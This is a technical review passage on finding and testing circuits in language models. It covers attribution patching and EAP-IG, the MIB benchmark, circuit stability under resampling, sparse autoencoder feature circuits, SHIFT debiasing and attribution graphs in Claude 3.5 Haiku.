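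Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, the overlap in components correlated with faithfulness at 0.86. The exceptions are in the middle of the range. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had an overlap of 0.58 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). That overlap is the same in both directions, but the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it on other tasks.

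### Why good single scores can give a bad circuit

An edge's isolated score measures the effect of corrupting that edge while all the others stay clean, but testing a small circuit for faithfulness involves corrupting perhaps 98% of the edges at once.

Two heads in an OR arrangement each get an exact score of zero in the clean run, so thresholding the scores removes both and the circuit's faithfulness is 0. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first, then keeps the other because removing both would break the behaviour. The resulting circuit is faithful but omits the first head.

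A search that removes one part at a time can keep parts that the circuit doesn't need. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which the output is the XOR of several parts, meaning it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If one part equals x₂ and two others both equal x₁, the two copies of x₁ cancel and the output is x₂. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, so the search keeps all three parts, although removing both copies would leave a correct circuit of one part. Hadad and colleagues offer methods with stronger guarantees, but they tested them on vision models, and each check can take a lot of computation.

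In real models, the effects of patching components alone also differ from their effects together. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, *MIB* found that circuits from exact edge patching were much less faithful than those from EAP-IG, deviating from the full model by an average of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. The exact method used fewer examples because it was slow, which may explain some of the difference.

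### The MIB comparison

*MIB* compares methods on four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a challenge part. Each model is tested only on the tasks it can do, which leaves 11 combinations of model and task.

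The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If k is the share of edges, its two measures are

CPR = area under f(C_k) from k = 0 to 1

CMD = area under |1 − f(C_k)| from k = 0 to 1

A high CPR means that the circuits perform well, and a CMD near 0 means that they behave like the full model. A separate test uses a small model that the researchers trained to solve IOI with a circuit they had designed. There the measure is AUROC, for edges in the planted circuit against those outside it. The first two columns are averages over the 11 combinations:

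| Method | CMD | CPR | AUROC for the planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, moving the embeddings | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| EAP, counterfactual baseline | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean baseline | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching of whole components, with IG | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
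| Random ranking | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG clearly beats EAP on CPR, but their average CMD is almost the same. CMD differs more in some individual settings. On IOI in Qwen, EAP-IG lowers it from 0.15 to 0.02, while on the ARC challenge questions in Llama, plain EAP does slightly better, at 0.18 against 0.22 for EAP-IG. Whole-component scores do badly partly because *MIB* counts a component as all its outgoing edges, so a circuit of a given size can hold very few components.

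The last column ranks the methods differently. EAP with a mean baseline is second best at finding the planted circuit, but its circuits are much less faithful than those of EAP with a counterfactual baseline. Exact edge patching has the lowest CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but its AUROC on the planted circuit is 0.28, worse than random. These results come from different models, so they don't show that the tests disagree on the same model, but they suggest that neither test can replace the other.

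CMD also depends very little on small circuits, because k is on a linear scale and circuits with up to 2% of the edges cover only 2% of the range. If a method's circuits were completely unfaithful at every tested size up to 2% of the edges and perfect from 5% onwards, the benchmark's rule for computing the area would give it a CMD of about 0.03. EAP and both versions of EAP-IG have a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small. For a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to study, the faithfulness of circuits of that size is more useful than the CMD.

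### Later entries

A 2025 competition added eight more methods to the comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports their results on test prompts that the entrants couldn't see. One team averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to remove. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact patching. On IOI in Qwen, it reached 1.88, compared with 1.63. CMD hardly changed. The team tested the averaged scores only on the two smallest models.

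Another team changed how edges are selected. Some edges raise the metric on one sample of prompts and lower it on another, so the team rescored the edges on many resampled sets and dropped those whose scores kept changing sign. It also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. On IOI in Llama, CPR rose from 2.08 to 2.39. But on the multiple-choice questions in the same model, CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG.

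A third method scores whole paths from input to output. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, where a random ranking scores 0.72. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is best on both measures. They didn't measure running time, so a small gain may have required a lot more computation.

### How stable circuits are

A search can find a circuit that is faithful on one set of prompts, and repeating the search can find a quite different one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts of the same task. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact patching and often larger than the mean with EAP, so the gradient estimate adds noise to an effect that already varies.

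That variation alone shouldn't make an average unreliable. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. But when many edges have averages close to the cut-off, small errors determine which ones are included in the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues then measured what happens to the circuits. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, ran EAP-IG on each, and compared every pair of circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The averages cover GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B:

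| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled with replacement | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A Jaccard index of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The Llama models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2 small. The rows aren't fully comparable because the last one leaves out the agreement task, whose prompts Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase. This omission probably lowers the error in that row, since agreement circuits had errors of about 0.75 when they tested different settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model.

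Changes to the method had even larger effects. On the greater-than task in that model, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges, with only 3 edges in common. On IOI, the circuit from EAP-IG shared only one edge with the circuit from a version that averages the gradients at the two ends.

The IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of the prompts. Because they reproduced the behaviour so poorly, it matters less that different searches found different circuits. The greater-than circuits are more worrying, because most had an error of about 0.2 and still differed widely. Méloux and colleagues note that several distinct circuits may explain a behaviour equally well, although a few borderline edges could also cause the differences.

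Some of the variation between circuits may reflect real differences in how the model computes. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, split addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and scored the edges of Gemma-2 2B on each. The edge rankings fell into roughly five groups. The model used different edges when the first number was longer than when the second was, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Its accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders. A single circuit for "addition" would average over these different computations.

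### Changing the ablation

The replacement value affects measured faithfulness as well as the scores. In the earlier linear example with three features, the faithfulness of a circuit containing only feature 2 ranges from 0.43 to 0.83, depending on what replaces the other two. In a nonlinear model, the differences can be less predictable.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders make this their main criticism in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). *MIB* cites them for the view that the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual IOI prompt contains a random name, the circuit has to account for the model's preference for the right name over that random one. *MIB* avoids inconsistency by fixing one counterfactual for each prompt, so its rankings hold only for those contrasts.

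Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding noise to the token embeddings in GPT-2 small, and the edges that EAP-IG found changed with the amount of noise. The overlap between circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2.

### Circuits without a contrasting prompt

*Beyond Patching* tries to remove the dependence on a corrupted prompt. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses paraphrases and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights:

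1. Write several paraphrases of each prompt and average their gradients.
2. Separate the gradients by layer, and by attention and MLP within each layer.
3. In each of these blocks, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the gradients.
4. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, multiplied by how consistently the block's gradients point the same way across prompts.

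The researchers hope that paraphrases share the gradient directions specific to the task but not those specific to the wording. They tested the method on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They report that it matched or beat EAP and EAP-IG, and that all of its top ten heads for IOI in GPT-2 small belonged to the known circuit.

The test still uses corrupted prompts. It replaces the activations of the highest-scoring parts with their corrupted activations and measures how quickly the metric moves away from its clean value. This shows whether the behaviour depends on those parts but, unlike the faithfulness test, it doesn't show whether they are enough to produce the behaviour alone. The method ranks heads and MLP matrices, so it doesn't identify edges.

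Even without a contrasting prompt, the method still partly depends on a baseline of zero. The gradient with respect to a weight equals the weight's input activation times the slope at its output, so it is zero when the activation is zero, just as relevance is with a zero baseline. Both factors in step 4 also ignore the scale of a block's gradients, so if all the gradients in one layer were a thousand times smaller, its heads would keep the same scores. A layer with consistent but tiny effects could therefore rank too high, which is a good reason to check the top of the ranking with exact patches.

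### Checking a circuit

For a claim that a particular circuit carries out a behaviour, the evidence above suggests the following procedure:

1. **State the contrast.** Report the baseline, the prompt pairs, the metric, the number of edges and the rule that selected them. Use the same baseline for the scores and the test, then repeat the test with a second baseline.
2. **Vary the prompts.** Repeat the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and on paraphrases, and report how often each edge appears. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8. If the task has natural subgroups, such as additions with different numbers of digits, score them separately before averaging.
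3. **Patch the top candidates exactly.** For 200 edges and 100 prompt pairs this takes 20,000 patched runs, compared with more than 3 million for every edge in GPT-2 small. Patch in both directions, since either one alone can miss a component.
4. **Test the whole circuit.** Measure its faithfulness on new prompts at the size being claimed, and compare it with random circuits of the same size.
5. **Sample the edges that scored low.** If exact patches of 300 randomly chosen edges show no effect above a chosen size, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the low-scoring edges have such an effect.

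Even 1% of the edges in GPT-2 small is more than 300 edges, so it makes sense to take extra samples where the linear estimate is known to fail, such as the queries and keys of heads with concentrated attention, and edges into or out of the first MLP layer. Patching edges one at a time also misses redundant edges. To find these, a researcher can run the circuit with everything else corrupted and restore the sampled edges in small groups. If faithfulness rises, the circuit was missing something that the full model uses.

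## Finding the sparse features behind an output

A circuit of heads and edges shows where a computation happens, but one head may do several unrelated jobs. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are narrower, and people can more often tell what they represent, so a list of the features behind an output comes closer to explaining it. The difficulty is that there are so many features. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a model with only six layers, using the embeddings and every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. That makes 19 SAEs with 32,768 features each, or about 620,000 features.

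Most features are off at any one token, and patching a feature that is zero on both prompts changes nothing. But the averages that Marks and colleagues report for each SAE add up to about 1,860 active features per token. Patching each of these separately takes about 11,000 runs for a six-token prompt and more than a million for 100 such prompts. Features active only on the contrasting prompt need further runs.

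### Gradients through an autoencoder

An SAE only approximates an activation a, so the calculation needs a term for what it misses:

a = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

As before, c is a constant vector, the d's are the features' directions and the f's are their strengths. The error term e is the part of a that the SAE fails to rebuild. Marks and colleagues substitute the right-hand side for a during the forward pass. The two sides are equal, so the model's output stays the same, but the f's and e are now variables in the computation and can have gradients. The steps are:

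1. Run the present prompt and record every feature strength fᵢ and error e.
2. Run the contrasting prompt and record its values, fᵢ′ and e′. If there is no contrasting prompt, use zeros.
3. Run a backward pass from M. If g is the gradient for the whole activation, the slope for feature i is dᵢ·g.
4. Estimate the effect of patching each feature as (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) × (dᵢ·g), and the effect of patching the error as (e′ − e)·g.
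5. Combine the scores over tokens and prompts.

With a contrasting prompt, the feature and error scores from one SAE at one position add up to (b − a)·g, the estimate for the whole activation, because c cancels. The error's score is therefore the part of that estimate that the features don't account for. This holds for a single gradient, but in their experiments Marks and colleagues average the slopes over ten points, as in integrated gradients.

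In step 3, if the program computes e by subtracting the reconstruction from a and lets gradients flow through that subtraction, raising f₁ by 1 adds d₁ to the reconstruction and subtracts d₁ from the error. The sum doesn't change, so every feature gets a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues fix this by treating e as a constant in the backward pass. But then gradients reach earlier layers only through the SAE, which makes those gradients wrong. Marks and colleagues therefore also copy the gradient from just after the inserted SAE to just before it, which restores the ordinary gradient for everything upstream.

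Marks and colleagues combine scores differently depending on the prompts. If all the prompts follow one template, they treat a feature at each position as a separate node and average its score over prompts. In ordinary text, the token at a given position has no fixed role, so they sum each feature's scores over positions, then average over prompts. Both procedures keep the signs of the scores, so in ordinary text a feature's opposite effects at different tokens can cancel.

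Scoring an edge between two features takes one more slope than scoring a single feature. The score is the change in the upstream feature, times the slope of the downstream feature with respect to the upstream one, times the slope of M with respect to the downstream feature. For edges that link the residual streams of successive layers, Marks and colleagues subtract the part of the effect that passes through the attention and MLP features in between, because those features have their own edges.

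### Subject–verb agreement with features and neurons

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence. The simplest is "The parents", and a harder one is "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". The contrasting prompt switches the subject between singular and plural, and M is the difference in log probability between the two verb forms. The researchers kept the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, was larger than a threshold, then measured faithfulness on new sentences.

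| | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes needed for about half the behaviour, Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Nodes needed for about half the behaviour, Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes to remove to eliminate the behaviour, Pythia-70M | a few | hundreds |
| Nodes to remove to eliminate the behaviour, Gemma-2-2B | a few | thousands |

The scores use each feature's value on the contrasting prompt as the baseline, while the faithfulness test replaces everything outside the circuit with its average at that position. This difference probably matters little here. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the average of a feature that tracks grammatical number is about halfway between its two values, so a linear score against the average would be about half as large and the ranking would hardly change.

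The comparison with neurons is less secure. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single entry of an activation vector, including the entries of attention outputs and the residual stream. Interpretability researchers more often mean the hidden units of an MLP, measured after the activation function. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared those hidden units with the entries of MLP outputs on the same kinds of sentence in Gemma-2-2B. At similar faithfulness, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller, which made them close in size to circuits of SAE features. The gap between 50,000 neurons and 500 features is also a factor of 100, so much of it may come from the choice of what to count as a neuron.

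Features seem easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of individual features and neurons from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on agreement averaged 62, and randomly chosen features averaged 53. The 30 neurons with the largest effects averaged 30.

### What the error terms carry

An error term counts as one node, but in Pythia-70M it is a vector of 512 numbers with no known interpretation. A circuit of 100 nodes that includes error terms is therefore larger and less interpretable than it looks. When Marks and colleagues removed all the error terms, the circuits lost much of their performance, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing only the attention and MLP errors reduced performance less.

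The quality of the individual SAEs fits this pattern. According to Marks and colleagues, replacing the residual stream at one layer with its SAE reconstruction raises the model's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58. The increase is at most 0.05 for an attention output and 0.15 for an MLP output. The residual stream holds everything that earlier layers have written, so an error there can affect all of that information. The SAE errors account for only about 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, but the model clearly uses some of the information in them.

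The circuits small enough to annotate by hand also cover less of the behaviour than you would expect from the headline numbers. Marks and colleagues obtained them by raising the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the intervening clause and help carry the subject's number to that point. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track the number of its main noun. This mechanism is plausible, but each circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21.

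### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

A more practical test of the features is to try using them to change what a model does. Marks and colleagues propose a procedure called SHIFT for classifiers that have learned the wrong cue. It doesn't need labelled examples that separate the wrong cue from the right one.

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by using gender alone. Biographies have no matched counterparts, so they used a zero baseline. The metric M was the negative log probability of the correct label.

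The resulting circuit had 67 features. The researchers looked at text that activates each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including one for female-related words in biographies of women. They set these 55 to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the final linear classifier on the original biased data.

The test set has equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier that ignores gender should predict it only 50% of the time. These are the accuracies in the 2024 preprint, in percent. The last column gives the lowest accuracy for any of the four groups:

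| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Sees only similarity to 20 job-related keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

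Choosing the features by human judgement worked as well overall as choosing them from labelled data, and better for the worst group. Marks and colleagues couldn't run SHIFT with neurons because almost none of the neurons were interpretable. For the neuron row, they instead used balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove. They also set those neurons to their means, whereas they set the features to zero.

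In this experiment, zeroing the features had roughly the effect that their interpretations predicted, which gives the feature scores good causal support. It is doubtful how far that support extends to harder cases. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the Bias in Bios dataset is too simple to validate SHIFT, though it doesn't conclude that the method is bad. Marks and colleagues describe many nodes in the circuit as simple detectors of gendered pronouns or names, so deleting those words from the biographies might work nearly as well as SHIFT. A harder test would use a cue that no short list of words can capture.

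The researchers also used the zero baseline to find circuits for thousands of behaviours that nobody had chosen in advance. They grouped passages of text by the model's activations or gradients on them, then scored features for each group. In one group of passages, the next word is "to". The circuit for this group contained two mechanisms, one for verbs and adjectives, as in "They were excited to", and another for objects, as in "They asked us to". The researchers call evaluating these groups an open problem, so such circuits are best treated as hypotheses.

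### In-context learning in a larger model

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model may continue with "slow". In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) tried to find the features behind this ability in Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They had to make several changes to the original procedure to get it to work.

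First, the prompts repeat the same few roles at many positions, so the researchers sorted tokens into types, such as inputs, arrows, outputs and newlines. Each node is one feature on one type of token, with its effects summed over all tokens of that type. This keeps a feature's role on arrows separate from its role on outputs.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also changed the metric M to measure the loss on every pair except the first, which gave the task features more weight. When M measured only the answer to the last pair, these features often had strongly negative effects on the other pairs. The researchers suspect that circuits for copying earlier text dominate the last prediction, or that the gradients weaken as they propagate back to the earlier pairs.

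For the faithfulness test, they replaced features with zero instead of the mean, which they consider better suited to features that are usually off. They searched only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18 layers, numbered from 0. The gradient estimates were worse in earlier layers, and the features there mostly respond to particular tokens. This excludes more than half the model, while Marks and colleagues excluded a third of Pythia-70M.

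With these changes, circuits of 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6. Disrupting a task required removing several hundred features, compared with tens in the earlier work. Kharlapenko and colleagues often saw several competing features for the same task, which may be why removing a few has little effect. The circuits were still specific, since removing a task's top features until its faithfulness fell to 0.3 usually did little damage to other tasks, except when the tasks were closely related, such as two kinds of translation.

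The circuits contain two main kinds of feature. Task-detection features respond when an example completes the task, and 97% of their total activation falls on output tokens. Task-execution features respond just before the answer, with 90% of their activation on arrows. The researchers had already found the execution features by breaking down the average activation at the arrows into a few features that preserve its effect. They then found the detection features through the circuit search.

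To test whether the detection features drive the execution features, they removed the detection features' directions, held the attention patterns fixed and measured the execution features' activation. It fell substantially for most tasks, but the link was unusually weak for two, naming a person's profession and turning a present-tense verb into its "-ing" form. The drop is stronger evidence of a causal link than high scores for both kinds of feature would be, since both could affect the answer without affecting each other.

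### Attribution graphs

SAEs leave the MLPs in place, so a route from one feature to a later one still passes through nonlinear neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this by training a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs. Each of its sparse features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues had used a simpler transcoder, which predicts the output of a single MLP.

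The researchers built transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When transcoders replaced the test model's MLPs, it chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a closer copy. They add back the transcoder's errors as constants, and they freeze each head's attention weights and each normalisation scale at their values on that prompt. The copy now reproduces the model's output exactly. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the activation function of each feature, so a feature's input before that function (its preactivation) is a plain sum:

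preactivation of feature t = sum over sources s of aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, the source, and w(s→t) is the total weight of s on t along all routes that don't pass through another feature. Each product aₛ × w(s→t) is an edge of the attribution graph. Token embeddings and errors also have edges into features, computed the same way. The edges are exact contributions within this frozen copy, with no Taylor approximation.

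An edge is also a relevance score with a baseline of zero. The general score for a baseline bₛ is (aₛ − bₛ) × w(s→t), and setting bₛ to zero gives Ameisen and colleagues' formula. We can check this by adding up the edges into a feature, which gives its whole preactivation rather than its difference from another prompt.

The edges are exact only up to the preactivation. A feature outputs zero unless its preactivation exceeds a threshold. For example, a feature with a threshold of 3 and a preactivation of 5 might receive 2.5 from one edge. Removing that edge's source lowers the preactivation to 2.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 5, twice what the edge contributed.

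A full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. The researchers prune it to the nodes with the most influence on the output, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand.

### What zero reveals and what a contrast reveals

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the test model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence. The graph has two main routes to that answer. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. The other starts from Jordan's name and promotes basketball. If the baseline were a contrasting prompt that named a footballer, the features for sports in general would have about the same activation on both prompts and would score near zero, even though suppressing them has a large effect on the answer. A zero baseline avoids this by comparing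 each activation with zero.

A zero baseline hides features whose inactivity affects the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, certain features promote replying that the model can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they have no outgoing edges, just as feature 3 in the earlier three-feature example had no relevance against a zero baseline. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing questions about Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking for features active on only one prompt in each pair. An open-source tool described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* has the same limit because it computes effects only for nonzero features.

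Subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's would bring these features into the graph, but the edges would no longer be exact. The weights w(s→t) include attention patterns and normalisation scales frozen on the first prompt, and these differ on the second. Part of the true difference between the prompts would therefore come from changes in the weights, which no edge represents.

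Because attention is frozen, the graphs also omit why the model attends to particular earlier words. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph for the next word traces "Sally" back to its first appearance, but doesn't show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connects the answer "B" to the option labelled B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that this omission makes many of their graphs "essentially useless". Ordinary attribution patching lets gradients pass through the attention weights, so it can at least approximate these effects.

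### Testing the graphs by intervention

Even a graph that reproduces the output exactly may not describe the mechanism the model uses. To check, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They usually set each feature in a group to the negative of its current value.

One test examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59. The graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the total. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit pathway weakened and the size pathways hardly changed. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 in the last place would give 92. The results therefore support the separation of the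 pathways better than they support this explanation of the last digit.

As a broader check, they added up the strengths of all paths between pairs of features and compared each sum with how removing the earlier feature affected the later one. The Spearman correlation was 0.72. Sums of this kind also predicted effects on the output better than direct edges alone or the size of a feature's activation.

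The researchers found worse agreement when they compared the whole frozen copy with the model. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the copy and the model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew from layer to layer, and the predicted sizes of the changes became inaccurate much faster than their directions. Larger transcoders made the size errors worse. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, since the real model rescales a disturbed residual stream and the copy doesn't.

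The tests of individual graphs are also more lenient than they look. An edge describes a change from aₛ to zero, but flipping the activation's sign changes it by twice as much, so the test mainly checks the direction of the effect. The researchers generally tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They also held attention fixed during the interventions, so these tests can't detect effects through attention.

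The features themselves may be too narrow or too broad. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. If several narrow features share an effect, it can look unimportant in each one's score. Cross-layer features can be too broad. They make the graph shorter and easier to read, but they merge steps that the model may carry out one after another. For a question about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen features, which cross-layer transcoders collapsed into features at the first layer.

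### Counting features in 2026

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used feature scores to compare two versions of GPT-2 small. Both had extra training on the same ordinary text, but one was trained adversarially, with small, deliberately harmful changes made to the token embeddings so that the model would learn to resist them. Both versions still solved the IOI task more than 99% of the time.

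Elimadi trained SAEs with 12,288 features on the residual stream entering block 8 of each version. M was the logit difference, and the baseline was the prompt with the two names swapped. At the name positions and the final position, 1,612 features were active in the standard model and 1,196 in the adversarially trained one. It took 343 features to reach 90% of the total absolute score in the standard model and 276 in the adversarially trained one. This count was higher for the standard model with SAEs trained from each of three random starting points.

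The causal check was less convincing. Elimadi set each active feature to zero and measured how far the model's predictions for all tokens shifted. On average, the results agreed with the scores, but they were reversed for one of the three starting points. Unlike the scores, the check replaces features with zero instead of their values on the swapped prompt, and it measures the whole distribution instead of the logit difference. It can't establish that the highest-scoring features cause the model to choose the right name.

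Fewer features didn't reliably mean a smaller circuit of heads and MLP layers. Elimadi searched for edges with EAP-IG and recorded the first circuit size tested that reached each level of faithfulness:

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 85% | 1,000 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 90% | 4,000 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 95% | 16,000 edges | 2,000 edges |

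The tie at 85% may hide a difference, because the sizes tested are far apart. Elimadi counts a circuit as faithful only at 85% or above, and by that standard the adversarially trained model never needs more edges. But most of the circuits in the earlier sections fall below 85%, and at 70% the model with fewer active features needs about twice as many edges.
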